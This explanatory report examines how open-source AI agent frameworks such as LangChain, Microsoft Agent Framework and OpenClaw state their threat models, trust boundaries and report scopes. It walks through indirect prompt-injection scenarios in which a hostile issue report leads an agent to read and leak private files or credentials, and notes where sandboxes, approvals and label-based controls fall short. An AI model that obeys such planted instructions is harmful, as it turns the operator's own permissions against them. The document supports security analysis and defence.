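# How open-source AI agent frameworks state their threat models and trust assumptions

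## What a threat model is and where agent frameworks state one

An agent framework is software that lets a language model call tools in a loop. The tools may search the web, open a file, run a command or send a message. Some frameworks, such as LangChain, are libraries that developers use to build their own applications. Others are ready-made agents that users install and run, such as OpenClaw, which takes requests through chat services like WhatsApp and Telegram and can act on the user's own files and accounts. Many of these projects are open source, and their maintainers usually publish a security policy with the code, most often in a file called SECURITY.md. The policy explains how to report a vulnerability and which reports count as one. To decide which reports count, maintainers have to take a position on whom they trust and which attackers they have in mind.

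The commitment matters because an agent acts with the permissions of its operator, the person who runs it, but much of the text that shapes its behaviour comes from people the operator has never met.

### The agent loop

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". It traces that loop for OpenClaw and similar agents. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) does the same for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the two accounts agree on the main points.

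An agent might have one tool that fetches issue reports (bug reports and requests that anyone may file on a software project's public page) and another that reads files on the operator's computer. The operator asks the agent to summarize one issue.

1. Input arrives. Here it is the operator's typed request. Agents that listen on chat services also react to incoming messages and timed triggers, and a component called the gateway checks who may address them.
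2. The framework assembles the context, meaning all the text that the model will receive: standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, saved memory, the earlier conversation and the new request.
3. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a piece of structured text naming a tool and its arguments. In this case it names the fetching tool and the issue. Nothing outside the model has changed yet.
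4. The framework executes the call with whatever accounts and permissions the operator has given it.
5. The framework appends the result, the text of the issue, to the context and queries the model again. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the model returns an answer and no further call.

At step 5, text from a stranger, the person who filed the issue, enters the same context as the operator's request. At step 4, the framework uses the operator's authority each time it executes a call. Because the steps repeat in a loop, text that enters on one pass influences the call that the framework executes on the next. If the issue includes a request for the contents of a private file, the model may respond with a call to the file-reading tool. The framework will then open the file, because the operator has permission to do so. The file's contents can then be included in the summary and go wherever it is sent.

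*Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of agent security, opens with a harsher, hypothetical version of this story. A developer asks OpenClaw to summarise recent issues, one of which contains hidden instructions. The agent reads the developer's cloud credentials, sends them to an outside address and deletes the project's version history. The logs show only ordinary tool calls. Chen and colleagues blame the design, which gives a planner that strangers can influence direct access to high-privilege execution.

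Strangers can also introduce text through tool descriptions, since third parties write many of the ones that the framework loads at step 2. According to Bolin, Codex includes a conversation's earlier messages and tool calls in the prompt for each new turn. A hostile issue can therefore still be in the context long after the summary is finished. Pirch and colleagues warn that when an agent condenses a long conversation into notes, injected material may end up in its memory and affect later behaviour.

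### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the text is in the request itself, and indirect when it is in content that the agent reads while doing its work. *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks* (Lazer, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tests the two kinds separately. The agent had to summarise a project status report, and it also had a tool for reading a secret file, which the task did not require. In the direct version, the malicious instruction was part of the user's request. In the indirect version, the request was harmless and the instruction was in the report. The test recorded separately whether the agent used the secret-reading tool and whether the secret appeared in its final answer; an agent can read the secret without revealing it.

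Direct injection is an attack only if the person typing is not the operator or has fewer rights than the operator. Operators who persuade their own agent to read their own files gain no access they didn't already have. The same prompt typed into a company's public chatbot would be an attack. Much of what a policy has to settle about direct injection therefore depends on who is supposed to be typing.

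No filter reliably removes indirect prompt injection. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says in its December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that current defences try to separate instructions from data in a technology that does not inherently do so. The NCSC suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security engineering, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider can induce to use its legitimate powers for the outsider's benefit. On that view, the practical task is to limit what the model can access.

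### Threat models and trust boundaries

A threat model states what a system protects, from whom, and on which assumptions. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, describes threat modeling as a form of risk assessment that covers both the attack and defence sides of a system. The Threat Modeling Manifesto lists four questions that practitioners often work from: what the system is, how it could fail, how its builders will respond, and whether that response was good enough.

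Lazer and colleagues state a short threat model for their own experiments. The things to protect include files, the ability to run commands, and the agent's memory. The attacker can submit malicious instructions, influence the content that an agent retrieves, supply crafted files, tamper with what goes into memory, and control or impersonate other agents. The attacker has not already broken into the host computer and has no administrator access or stolen credentials. These limits matter as much as the rest of the model. Anyone who starts with administrator access can defeat nearly every control an agent has, so an experiment that allowed it would reveal little about the framework.

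In a threat model, a trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between components that are trusted to different degrees. Lazer and colleagues add that the receiving component must independently check what authority the incoming material has. In the issue example, one boundary is between the issue's text and the model, and another is between the model's tool call and the operator's files. Researchers do not agree on a standard list of boundaries. Lazer and colleagues list seven, including one between cooperating agents. Chen and colleagues also list seven, but theirs include the supply chain for third-party extensions. Pirch and colleagues, who compare agents with operating systems, list only three.

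A boundary drawn on a diagram needs a mechanism to enforce it, and sandboxes and approval prompts are two very common ones. A sandbox uses the operating system, a container or a virtual machine to isolate a process, so that the process cannot open a file outside the sandbox, whatever the model outputs. An approval prompt is a request for a person to confirm an action before the agent takes it.

A sandbox protects only against actions that run inside it. As Bolin described it in January 2026, Codex's sandbox covers the shell tool that Codex provides, and tools from outside servers have to supply their own safeguards. An approval prompt depends on the user paying attention. Pirch and colleagues note that a malicious extension can exploit approval fatigue and users' habit of granting more access than a task needs.

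A skill, one of the two common forms of extension, is an installable package of instructions, sometimes with code. The instructions only describe how to reach a goal, and the model's output at run time determines which tools the agent uses. The same skill can therefore lead to different actions on different runs, unlike an ordinary plug-in with fixed behaviour.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to external tools and data. An application, called the host, connects through a client to servers that offer tools. In July 2026 the MCP project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main development kits. The June 2026 draft of the MCP specification requires hosts to obtain the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool. It also warns that tool descriptions should not be trusted unless they come from a trusted server. The draft states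 that the protocol "cannot enforce these security principles", which leaves enforcement to whoever builds the host.

### Libraries and finished agents

The maintainers of a library never see the final application, so they do not know whether a developer will connect it to a read-only weather service or a payroll database, or whether its users will be colleagues or strangers. They can supply controls and advice, but the developer decides which controls to switch on. LangChain's *Security policy*, as of 23 November 2026, therefore advises developers to limit permissions and to assume that the model may use any credentials in any way those credentials allow. If a database login can delete records, the developer should expect that the model may delete some. LangChain's 2024 bounty rules referred researchers to its guidelines to learn what LangChain counted as "a security vulnerability vs. developer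 responsibility".

That argument is weaker for the maintainers of a finished agent, because they choose the defaults, such as whether the sandbox is on and which tools the agent has when a new user starts the program. Most users will probably keep these defaults, so the maintainers are making security decisions for people who may never read the policy.

The distinction between libraries and finished agents is one of degree, because libraries also have defaults and operators can reconfigure a finished agent into something its maintainers never intended. The distinction still predicts fairly well where each kind of project will place responsibility.

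### Where the statements are

Maintainers state their threat models in at least four places: the security policy, the general documentation, a separate threat-model file, and the rules of a bug-bounty programme, through which companies invite and often pay for vulnerability reports. A project may use more than one of these. LangChain uses its documentation page to refer researchers to a bounty programme with its own exclusions, and the MCP project keeps a short summary on its website and the full trust model in a repository.

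When a project describes its security assumptions in several documents, those documents can disagree. In OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, as of 27 November 2026, a diagram labels a Docker sandbox (a container) as the default place for running tools. A mirrored 2026 copy of OpenClaw's security policy lists sandbox mode as off by default, with commands running directly on the host. The two documents may date from different months, and the default may have changed in between. Even so, a user who read only one of them could be wrong about whether tools run in a sandbox by default.

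### The two jobs of a policy

Maintainers write a security policy mostly to sort incoming reports, so that they can spend their time on defects they can fix, but users read it mostly for advice on what is safe.

In OpenClaw's documents, a threat can rank high in the threat model and still be out of scope for reports. The November threat-model page gives direct prompt injection the highest priority, with high likelihood and critical impact, and ranks injection through fetched content one step lower. The same page lists as out of scope any attack chain that consists of prompt injection alone, without bypassing a boundary (an enforced control, such as a login check or a sandbox). The page defers to SECURITY.md, "not this page", for the scope of reports. That reference replaced a sentence in a May 2026 version that read "Nothing is explicitly out of scope for this threat model".

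A threat can be grave and still be out of scope, because it may involve no defect in the maintainers' code. In the issue example, every component worked as designed. "Out of scope" then means "not ours to fix", but a user can easily take it to mean "not dangerous". Whether maintainers are entitled to draw the line there is disputed.

This sorting also affects what gets published. When maintainers accept a report, they normally publish an advisory, a notice describing the vulnerability. Some advisories receive a CVE, a public identifier for the flaw. For example, under the Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy*, researchers report through GitHub, which also issues the CVE. Declined reports often lead to neither, so a low number of advisories may mean that the code is sound or that the scope is narrow.

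### Five questions for reading a policy

Policies differ in length and vocabulary, and many never use the words "threat model". Five questions make them comparable.

1. Which attackers do the maintainers name? The stranger who files an issue, the author of a skill and a second user on the same machine have different powers. A control that stops one may do nothing about another.

2. What do the maintainers trust? Candidates include the operator, the host computer, installed extensions and the model. Pirch and colleagues treat the model as completely untrusted, on the grounds that nobody can expect models to resist manipulation in the foreseeable future. Anyone who accepts that premise must ask of every control whether it still holds once the model is under an attacker's influence.

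3. Which mechanisms do they count as boundaries? A sandbox qualifies on any account. A line in the agent's instructions forbidding it to open private files does not, because it works only through the model and later text can override it. The word is slippery even within one project: OpenClaw's diagram has a trust boundary for external content whose listed protections are tags around the text and an inserted security notice, both of which depend on how the model responds to them.

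4. Who must enforce those boundaries? It may be the framework, the developer or the operator. Some MCP servers run as local programs that the client starts itself, and the Model Context Protocol policy assigns isolation in that arrangement to whoever deploys the server with reduced privileges. A boundary that every party assigns to another has no one enforcing it.

5. Which reports do they refuse, and why? Some refusals rest on a judgement about responsibility, others on workload. The current bounty rules of LangChain exclude reports that come mainly from AI or automated tools without manual validation and a working demonstration. That exclusion spares the maintainers a flood of weak submissions, and a flaw described in such a report may be perfectly real.

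## What libraries for building agents say

The company LangChain maintains two open-source libraries for building agents. One is its original library, also called LangChain, and the other is Deep Agents, a more complete kit built on top of it. Microsoft maintains Microsoft Agent Framework, an open-source library for Python and .NET. All three leave most of the security work to developers. They differ in how much they address hostile text that an agent reads while it works, and only Microsoft's library has a built-in control aimed at it.

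### LangChain's advice to developers

On its policy page, as of 23 November 2026, LangChain tells developers to limit permissions, be cautious about what the model may do with them, and combine several layers of protection, such as read-only access inside a sandbox. It says it recommends layering because fine-tuning and good design can make the model's mistakes less likely but cannot eliminate them. LangChain compares the model to a person who makes mistakes. It does not discuss outsiders who try to mislead the model.

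The page's three example scenarios all start with a user's request. In the first, a user asks an agent with file access to delete or read something it shouldn't. In the second, a user asks the agent to write malicious data to an outside service or delete data from it. In the third, a user asks the agent to drop a database table. LangChain recommends confining the agent to one directory, issuing read-only keys and restricting the database login to the tables the agent needs. The page describes no case in which an instruction arrives inside a web page, an email or an issue report.

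The omission matters less for destructive actions, because an agent with a read-only login cannot drop a table, whoever asked for it. Disclosure is harder to prevent. If the suspected attacker is the user, a developer can limit the agent's permissions to what that user may see, and then no request from the user will reveal too much. This limit doesn't help when the suspected attacker is the author of an issue report, because the user may be allowed to read a private file and the agent can still copy its contents to a place where the attacker will find them. Of LangChain's suggestions, a proxy to control outgoing requests addresses this problem most directly, but LangChain mentions it only in a list of examples.

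### LangChain's rules for reports

In 2024 LangChain joined huntr, a bounty platform run by the security company Protect AI. LangChain's *Updated security policy* from that year excluded code from bounties by package and directory. Reports on the langchain-experimental package earned no bounty, and LangChain said it would mark them as "interesting or waste of time" and publish them. It also excluded the tool directories, reasoning that tools interact with the real world and that developers are responsible for securing their own tools. Code that already carried a security notice would probably not qualify either. The rules did not mention prompt injection by name.

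These exclusions covered much of the code that turns a model's output into actions. They also meant that once the maintainers had documented a component as risky, a researcher who proved the risk would probably not be paid. A fair defence is that a component built to run generated code is working as intended when it does so, but the warning still helps only the developers who read it.

On huntr's list of LangChain reports from 2024, two that led to CVEs earned bounties of only $125 each. Others were marked as duplicates, "informative" or "not applicable", including one that described how to bypass the fixes for two earlier CVEs.

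Early in 2025, Microsoft's security team reviewed LangChain and found several security issues in langchain-experimental and in langchain-community, the package of third-party integrations (Microsoft, 2025, *Microsoft and LangChain*). Both packages are optional, and the bounty rules had wholly or partly excluded them. Microsoft was concerned that customers might use them without knowing how they differ from LangChain's core. Michael Scovetta, a security manager at Microsoft, said the team had identified several improvements to make before Microsoft used LangChain in its own production systems.

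Microsoft did not say how many issues there were or how severe they were, so its account shows only that a large user with its own security staff did not consider the optional packages ready. Microsoft also had commercial interests on both sides, since it sells cloud services to LangChain's users and maintained two competing frameworks at the time. It responded to the issues by contributing engineering hours, automated checks to stop insecure code from being merged, and help with documentation. Marlene Mhangami, who wrote the post, told a reader in the comments that LangGraph, LangChain's library for building custom agent loops, was "mostly secure because it falls under core". She based that judgement on where the code sits, and the post contains no separate findings on LangGraph.

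LangChain's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated on 9 February 2026, sorts reports mainly by their impact. It covers repositories that LangChain maintains and that get roughly 50,000 or more downloads a day. The policy still excludes langchain-experimental, and it accepts reports on langchain-community without paying for them. It no longer excludes tools as a class. "Prompt injection without demonstrated exploitability", missing security headers and the absence of rate limits are usually out of scope unless the researcher demonstrates concrete security impact.

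The February wording left it unclear whether the policy covered an important kind of attack, in which a hostile document makes an agent leak a private file. A researcher who showed this happening would have demonstrated an exploit in the ordinary sense. But the same policy always excludes issues that affect only LangChain's users and involve no vulnerability under LangChain's control, and in this case every component may have worked as designed.

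In its rules for open-source reports on the bounty platform Intigriti, as of 4 December 2026, LangChain states that frameworks "are not designed to protect against a model being manipulated through its inputs". Prompt injection counts only when it exploits a flaw in the framework's code. If a hostile document leads the model to call a permitted tool and leak a file, LangChain does not consider that a vulnerability in its framework. But the report is in scope if the document leads the model to produce output that the framework handles in an unsafe way, running code that no tool allowed.

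Two other exclusions on the Intigriti page could matter a good deal. LangChain rejects flaws that occur only in non-default configurations, but also says it is most interested in default behaviour and "the configurations developers commonly use". The rules do not specify whether a flaw in a common but non-default configuration is in scope. LangChain also excludes templates, examples and starter projects because they are not part of a framework's code. Developers copy such material into real applications, so a flaw in it can reach users despite being out of scope.

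By 4 December, LangChain had accepted 25 of the 190 submissions researchers had made and paid out $13,250, although the same page describes the programme as one without bounties. LangChain does not break the rejections down by reason, so the figures don't show how many concerned prompt injection.

### Deep Agents and "trust the LLM"

LangChain presents Deep Agents as a ready-to-run agent. It comes with file tools, sub-agents, skills and a system for managing long conversations, and developers can replace any of these. It is closer to a finished agent than the original LangChain library is. LangChain also distributes Deep Agents Code, a ready-made version that runs in a terminal.

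As of early December 2026, the reference page for Deep Agents describes the library's security approach as "trust the LLM". The agent can do anything its tools allow, and LangChain tells developers to enforce limits at the tools or the sandbox, "not by expecting the model to self-police".

LangChain's slogan about trusting the model is misleading. It accurately describes the library, which does not check whether the model's tool calls are wise, but it would be dangerous as advice. LangChain in fact advises developers to build limits as if the model's judgement might fail. Pirch and colleagues start from the opposite slogan, that the model is completely untrusted, but a developer who followed either their slogan or LangChain's advice would put the limits outside the model.

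If an agent is misled, for example by a hostile issue report, the damage its tool calls can do depends largely on the backend, the component that carries out its file and shell operations. One Deep Agents backend keeps files in the conversation's temporary state, so the file tools never touch the real disk. Another reads and writes real files. A third adds shell commands that run directly on the host computer, and LangChain describes it as "unrestricted". Others run commands in containers, virtual machines or remote environments.

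Developers can also set access rules for file operations. With the backend for real files, the library checks the rules against both the path the model requested and the target of any symbolic link (a file that points to another location). A flaw in that check would be a defect in LangChain's code, and a hostile document that exploited it would meet the Intigriti test. If the model reads a file that the rules permit, LangChain has nothing to fix. The file rules are not enough on their own if a developer enables the unrestricted shell, because shell commands can reach the same files.

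In March 2026 John Kennedy proposed a fuller threat model for the Deep Agents repository. The draft maps nine components, five trust boundaries, ten data flows and six threats. It covers several parts of the project, including the core library, the command-line program and the connections to sandboxes. It names human approval as the primary security control.

That choice does not fit neatly with the reference page, which directs developers to the tools and the sandbox. The two positions are compatible, since an approval prompt is a limit on a tool, but approval depends on an attentive person, while a sandbox works unattended. A library has nobody in that role until the developer builds an interface and decides who will use it. Deep Agents can also hand work to sub-agents that run in the background on remote servers, where close supervision is probably hardest.

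Kennedy submitted the Deep Agents document as a draft, which did not by itself commit LangChain to anything. In April 2026, Kennedy proposed similar documents for two LangChain packages. The one for langchain-core maps 11 components and six trust boundaries, lists six threats and records four as dismissed. On Intigriti, LangChain now tells researchers that some repositories, which it does not name, contain a threat-model file with their trust boundaries and the risks the project has already accepted.

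Such a file lets researchers learn before they start work that the maintainers know of a risk and will not treat it as a vulnerability. It also makes the maintainers' reasoning public, so outsiders can dispute it.

### Microsoft Agent Framework

On the safety page for Agent Framework, in a version that links to a feature announced in May 2026, Microsoft calls agent security a shared responsibility. It says the framework supplies the building blocks, while developers must validate inputs, secure data flows and configure tools. But nearly every recommendation on the page is a task for the developer. The framework does not manage authentication or encryption for outside services. It also does not limit input length or request rate, because Microsoft cannot know what is reasonable for a given application.

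Microsoft is much more explicit than LangChain about what not to trust. Every message in an agent's context has a role, which the model uses to interpret the message, and Microsoft assigns a level of trust to each role.

| Role | What it contains | Microsoft's trust level |
|---|---|---|
| System | Standing instructions from the developer | Highest; must never contain untrusted input |
| User | Requests from the person using the application | Untrusted; may contain prompt injection or malicious content |
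| Assistant | The model's own output | Untrusted; the model is an external system |
| Tool | Results returned by tools | Untrusted; may contain outside data or text that users influenced |

Only the system role is trusted, and the developer has to keep untrusted content out of it. The framework helps by giving untyped text the user role. But extensions that supply saved history or background information can insert messages in any role, including system, and Microsoft warns that an attacker who compromised conversation storage could change a message's role to give it more authority. The table is therefore mostly a rule for developers to follow.

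LangChain's Deep Agents can load skills and memory files into the system prompt. If a developer loads these files from a place that outsiders can edit, an outsider's text enters the context with the authority of standing instructions.

Microsoft names indirect prompt injection and gives the example of a retrieved document whose hidden instructions make the model leak data through tool calls. In one passage, it ties the risk to a compromised data store. This is too narrow, because an attacker can put instructions in a public issue without compromising anything. Microsoft corrects this in a later passage, warning that any data retrieved by tools may be hostile.

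The defaults are looser than the table suggests. Microsoft treats the model's output as untrusted, yet by default its framework runs every tool without asking the user for approval. Microsoft advises developers to require approval for tools that change data, expose sensitive information or cannot be undone, and to validate every argument the model supplies as they would input from a stranger on a website. Validation catches a path that leads outside the permitted directory, but not a call whose arguments are each valid but harmful in combination, such as one that sends the contents of a permitted file to a permitted but wrong recipient.

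### How FIDES works

FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System), an optional part of Agent Framework, addresses such combinations. Microsoft announced it on 20 May 2026 in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*. It uses information-flow control, which labels data by source and sensitivity and then restricts where the data may go. The design follows research by Costa, Salem and colleagues (2025), who analysed which security properties a system can enforce by tracking labels while an agent runs.

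Each piece of content has two labels. Its integrity is trusted or untrusted. Its confidentiality is public, private or user identity, the last of which covers personal data and credentials. The framework combines labels by taking the more restrictive value on each scale, so that:

- untrusted overrides trusted;
- user identity overrides private, and private overrides public.

The context's label combines the labels of everything the model has read during the run. Before a tool runs, the framework compares this label with what the developer has declared the tool will accept, without involving the model. The tool must accept untrusted contexts if the context is untrusted, and the context's confidentiality must not exceed the tool's limit.

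Microsoft's documentation describes an agent that sorts issue reports and can also read and write files and post public comments. In the example, a stranger submits an issue with hidden instructions to publish a file of secrets.

1. The agent reads the issue. The developer's tool labels the text untrusted and public, and the context takes on the same labels.
2. The model is fooled and asks to read the secrets. The framework allows this. The developer has labelled file contents private, so the context is now untrusted and private.
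3. The model tries to post the secrets as a comment. The comment tool accepts nothing above public, and the framework blocks the call.
4. If the issue had asked the agent to overwrite a file instead, the framework would have refused that call too, because the developer declared that the writing tool does not accept an untrusted context.

The attack manipulates the model but fails to get data out of the system. In the test by Lazer and colleagues, this would count as a read without a disclosure.

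FIDES adds another layer by default, but Microsoft switched it off for the example. The framework replaces untrusted text with a reference, and a second model with no tools reads the original and writes a summary, which remains untrusted. The main agent can still ask to inspect the original, and Microsoft's safeguard is a log entry.

### What FIDES depends on

Comparing the same labels always leads to the same decision, but people assign the labels. In the May announcement, Microsoft said the framework would treat output from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, and asked developers whether a stricter default would be better. In its documentation, Microsoft gives the default as untrusted and public. Microsoft probably tightened the setting after the announcement, but a developer who had read only the post could easily rely on the wrong default.

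Even the stricter default covers only integrity, one of the two scales. Microsoft describes this default as failing closed, which means that a forgotten label leads to a refusal. But if a developer forgets to label a tool that reads payroll records, the data is marked public, so the limit on public comments doesn't block it.

Microsoft's explanations of its example are also inconsistent. The announcement says FIDES will refuse to post a comment while any untrusted content is in the context. In the step-by-step account, however, the framework refuses because the context has become private, and the sample code gives the comment tool a confidentiality limit but no integrity rule. If the step-by-step account is right, a hostile issue could still influence what the agent says in a comment that contains only public information. An integrity rule would prevent that, but it would also stop the agent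 from replying to any issue it had just read.

Microsoft acknowledges that once untrusted text enters the context, the rest of the run stays untrusted unless the developer explicitly removes the text. This is the method's main drawback, because the rules would constantly block an agent whose whole job is to act on messages from strangers, and the developer would be under pressure to relax them.

Developers can have the framework ask a person for approval instead of refusing an action that breaks a rule, as the sample code does. Microsoft recommends blocking these actions outright in production systems in low-trust environments. Approval prompts may still work better here than in an ordinary agent, because people who see a prompt only when a rule has been broken have more reason to read it. Microsoft argues in *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents*, based on its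 earlier research, that tracking labels can reduce the need for human intervention.

FIDES is still experimental, and Microsoft's documentation describes it as available only in Python. According to Releasebot's *Agent Framework Updates & Release Notes*, version 1.26.0, released on 13 November 2026, fixed several problems in how FIDES handles saved conversations. Labels have to survive when an application saves and reloads a conversation. The new version treats reloaded messages conservatively if they have no record of their origin, and it rejects a stored history that has changed.

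Microsoft's FIDES shows that a framework can at least be designed to limit what a manipulated model does. LangChain's statement that frameworks are not designed to protect against such a model therefore reflects a design choice. LangChain could fairly reply that FIDES works only with labels and limits that the developer supplies, so much of the responsibility stays with the developer, as its own policy says. But FIDES changes what counts as a defect. If hostile text gets past a FIDES check because the framework combined two labels wrongly, the fault is in the framework's code, and a report of it would qualify even under a rule as strict as LangChain's.

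### What the developer has to supply

A developer who builds the issue-summarising agent with any of these libraries must choose the account it runs under, the directory or container that confines it, and the tools that need approval. Someone must be available to give that approval. With FIDES, the developer must also label the data and set limits on the tools. The maintainers could not make these choices well because they never see the finished application.

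Other gaps depend less on the application. Without knowing anything about it, maintainers can decide whether tools run without approval and whether network access starts open or closed. Microsoft has begun to tighten some of these settings. According to the notes that Releasebot reproduces for version 1.28.0 of the .NET edition, from November 2026, certain workflows can now contact only the hosts on a list the developer supplies, and an empty list blocks every request. Microsoft marked this as a breaking change, meaning existing applications may stop working until their developers adapt them. That risk helps explain why maintainers hesitate to make defaults stricter.

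Developers must also trust the packages they install. LangChain lists attacks on its build and release process as a priority for bounty reports. On its safety page, Microsoft tells developers to vet extensions but does not discuss the framework's own Python package. Microsoft reported that someone without authorisation uploaded two credential-stealing versions of that package to the Python package index on 17 November 2026.

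The operators who run these applications may never see this security guidance. LangChain suggests that developers consult their own security team, but neither company asks developers in its guidance to tell operators which tools run without approval, what the agent can access or whose text it will read.

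## What ready-made agents say

With a ready-made agent, the security decisions that the maintainers leave open usually fall to the operator, who may know little about security.

OpenClaw, Hermes Agent and OpenCode are ready-made open-source agents. Hermes Agent, from the AI company Nous Research, is a personal assistant that works in a terminal or through chat services, much like OpenClaw. OpenCode is a coding assistant that runs on the programmer's computer. All three run commands with the operator's access unless the operator sets up isolation. The three projects differ mainly in which of their agent's controls they treat as security boundaries, and therefore in which failures they accept as vulnerabilities.

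### OpenClaw's trusted operator

OpenClaw builds its trust model around the gateway, the component that receives messages and passes them to agents. As of September 2026, its *Security trust model* states that OpenClaw supports "one trust boundary per gateway", meaning a single operator or a team whose members trust each other. Everyone who can message an agent shares the authority of its tools. If the agent can read the payroll file, anyone allowed to message it can ask for the contents.

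In OpenClaw, a session is one conversation with an agent. The gateway uses the session's identifier only to route incoming messages, and the identifier does not prove that the sender has a right to see the conversation. OpenClaw closes without action any report that one colleague can read the transcript of another's session on a shared gateway, though this would be a serious flaw on a website with many customers. By default, any agent that has tools and runs outside a sandbox can list, read and search every session on the gateway. Operators can restrict this access, but OpenClaw tells them to run separate gateways if their users might attack each other.

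OpenClaw's trust model now covers more people than it did at first. OpenClaw's *Security* (2026), dated 26 February, describes a personal assistant with one trusted operator. By July, the project had added teams whose members trust each other and listed group chats as a supported use. This was partly a change of emphasis, because the project had already accepted that a company might share one agent for business purposes. The change still weakens the case for trusting everyone who can message the agent, because colleagues may have different rights to see the payroll file, and an outsider may have stolen one colleague's chat account.

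OpenClaw advises operators to decide first who can talk to the agent, then where it can act, and to assume that attackers can manipulate the model. The default settings are strictest about who can talk to it. OpenClaw's *Security*, as of October 2026, states that on an ordinary installation the gateway accepts connections only from the same computer, and most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code instead of processing the message. The defaults are much looser once a message gets through. The agent runs commands on the host without asking for approval, which OpenClaw describes as "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself".

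OpenClaw's *Prompt injection*, as of September 2026, acknowledges that checking senders does not stop indirect prompt injection, and recommends a strong model as the "first and cheapest layer" of defence. It cites a 2026 contest with 272,000 attacks, in which the success rate was 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The contest counted an attack as successful only if the agent both took the harmful action and hid it from the user, so these rates leave out harmful actions that the agent took openly. An attacker can usually make repeated attempts, and at a rate of 0.5%, about one in 200 succeeds.

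OpenClaw tells operators to use enforced limits, such as a sandbox, rather than rely on the model alone wherever they could not accept the damage from a successful attack. Its reason is that published attacks have succeeded more than 80% of the time against leading defences once the attacker adapted to them.

### Trusted files and plugins

OpenClaw also trusts the host computer and its own settings directory. It treats anyone who can change those files as a trusted operator, and a report that requires such access is out of scope. Lazer and colleagues similarly excluded attackers with administrator access from their experiments.

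The reasoning is less convincing for the files that hold the agent's memory. In a copy of the policy mirrored by 20 March 2026, OpenClaw treats memory files as trusted because anyone who can edit them has already crossed the boundary. For example, it will not accept a report that an attacker wrote malicious content into a memory file and the agent later retrieved it. But the agent can also write files in its workspace, and the policy describes the model as "not a trusted principal", meaning that its decisions carry no authority. A hostile web page could therefore lead an untrusted model to write to a file that OpenClaw trusts, without any outsider gaining access to the computer. It is unclear from the policy whether OpenClaw would accept a report of such an attack.

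OSV's *GHSA cwj3 vqpp pmxr* (2026), an advisory in a public vulnerability database, describes a flaw in the guard that limits which settings an OpenClaw agent may change. The maintainers rated the flaw high severity even though only the owner could reach the vulnerable entry point. They reasoned that the model is not trusted, and that the guard was the explicit boundary between the model and the operator's saved settings. Their fix replaced a list of forbidden changes with a short list of permitted ones. OpenClaw's policy describes no comparable guard for memory files.

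Plugins load inside the gateway's own process and can do anything OpenClaw can. The OpenClaw release of 19 February 2026 already described them as trusted code. Within about a month, OpenClaw's maintainers went further in *docs(security): clarify trusted plugin boundary*, which gives an installed plugin the same trust as any other program on the host. Researchers now have to show that someone bypassed a control, for example by loading a plugin without authentication. Showing that a plugin did harm after the operator installed it is not enough.

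This position led to an odd advisory, which clarifies a trust boundary instead of reporting a flaw. GitLab's *GHSA-ff98-w8hj-qrxf* (2026), dated 3 March, records that a function through which plugins run commands is part of the trusted boundary. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25454* (2026), which covers the same advisory, adds that the function crosses no additional boundary because plugins already had OpenClaw's full privileges, and advises operators to install only plugins they trust. The record still has a severity score of 6.9 out of 10. A count of OpenClaw's advisories will include this clarification alongside real flaws.

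Trusting installed code is ordinary practice, and a text editor's maintainers would not usually accept a malicious extension as a flaw in the editor. OpenClaw's case is harder because the project also runs ClawHub, the marketplace where operators get skills. Its maintainers tell operators to treat skill folders as trusted code, just like plugins. On its threat-model page, as of 27 November 2026, OpenClaw acknowledges that installed skills run with the agent's privileges and without a sandbox, and it lists building one among its most urgent recommendations.

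### How OpenClaw narrowed its exclusion of prompt injection

In January 2026, OpenClaw's maintainers warned users in the documentation that prompt injection "is not solved". But on 8 February, their policy listed "Prompt injection attacks" as out of scope without qualification. The only other exclusions were public internet exposure and uses that the documentation advises against.

The OpenClaw release of 22 February kept the exclusion for prompt injection and added two more, one for hostile operators who share a gateway and one for reports that require write access to trusted files. By 20 March, OpenClaw had narrowed the prompt injection exclusion to attacks that use nothing else, "without a policy/auth/sandbox boundary bypass".

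The two versions differ on whether a sandbox escape counts when a hostile issue caused it. Read literally, the February wording excluded such an escape, even though an enforced control had failed, while the March wording includes it. Both versions exclude cases where the issue leads the agent to send a private file through a tool it was allowed to use. The maintainers may have intended the narrower exclusion all along, but the February text gave researchers little reason to submit a sandbox escape that began with prompt injection.

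On a default installation, the revision changes less than it seems to. The sandbox is off and commands run without approval, so a web page that gets the agent to run a command on the host has bypassed almost nothing. OpenClaw also excludes reports that claim only that a command ran on the host while the sandbox was off. Some guards remain, such as one on settings and another that stops the agent from fetching addresses on the internal network. Operators who have switched on the optional controls gain most from the March wording, because they have more boundaries that an attack could bypass.

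It is unclear how far approval prompts count as one of those boundaries. In its March policy, OpenClaw named approvals as one source of its security boundaries but also called them guardrails against accidental commands. These descriptions are consistent if approvals restrain the model but do not separate one user from another. In May, OpenClaw included approval among the boundaries whose bypass would make a report count. By September, it warned that approvals cannot account for every way a program might load other code, and it directed operators to sandboxing and separate hosts for strong protection.

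OpenClaw also asks researchers to work within its trust model when they submit a report. For the fastest handling, a report should state that it does not rely on hostile operators sharing a gateway and explain why no exclusion applies. A later version of these rules adds that claims about a released version need evidence from the published package. The rules help a small team handle the many automated reports it receives, but they make it hard to use a report to argue that the trust model itself is wrong.

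### "Nothing is out of scope"

On its trust site, OpenClaw describes a security programme for the whole project and states that "Nothing is out of scope". The text is undated, but the policy of 8 February already referred researchers to the site for instructions. The site also hosts OpenClaw's *Threat Model*, a list of 37 threats. The maintainers rate 6 critical, 16 high, 12 medium and 3 low. Four of the critical threats involve malicious skills, and the other two are direct prompt injection and unauthorised command execution.

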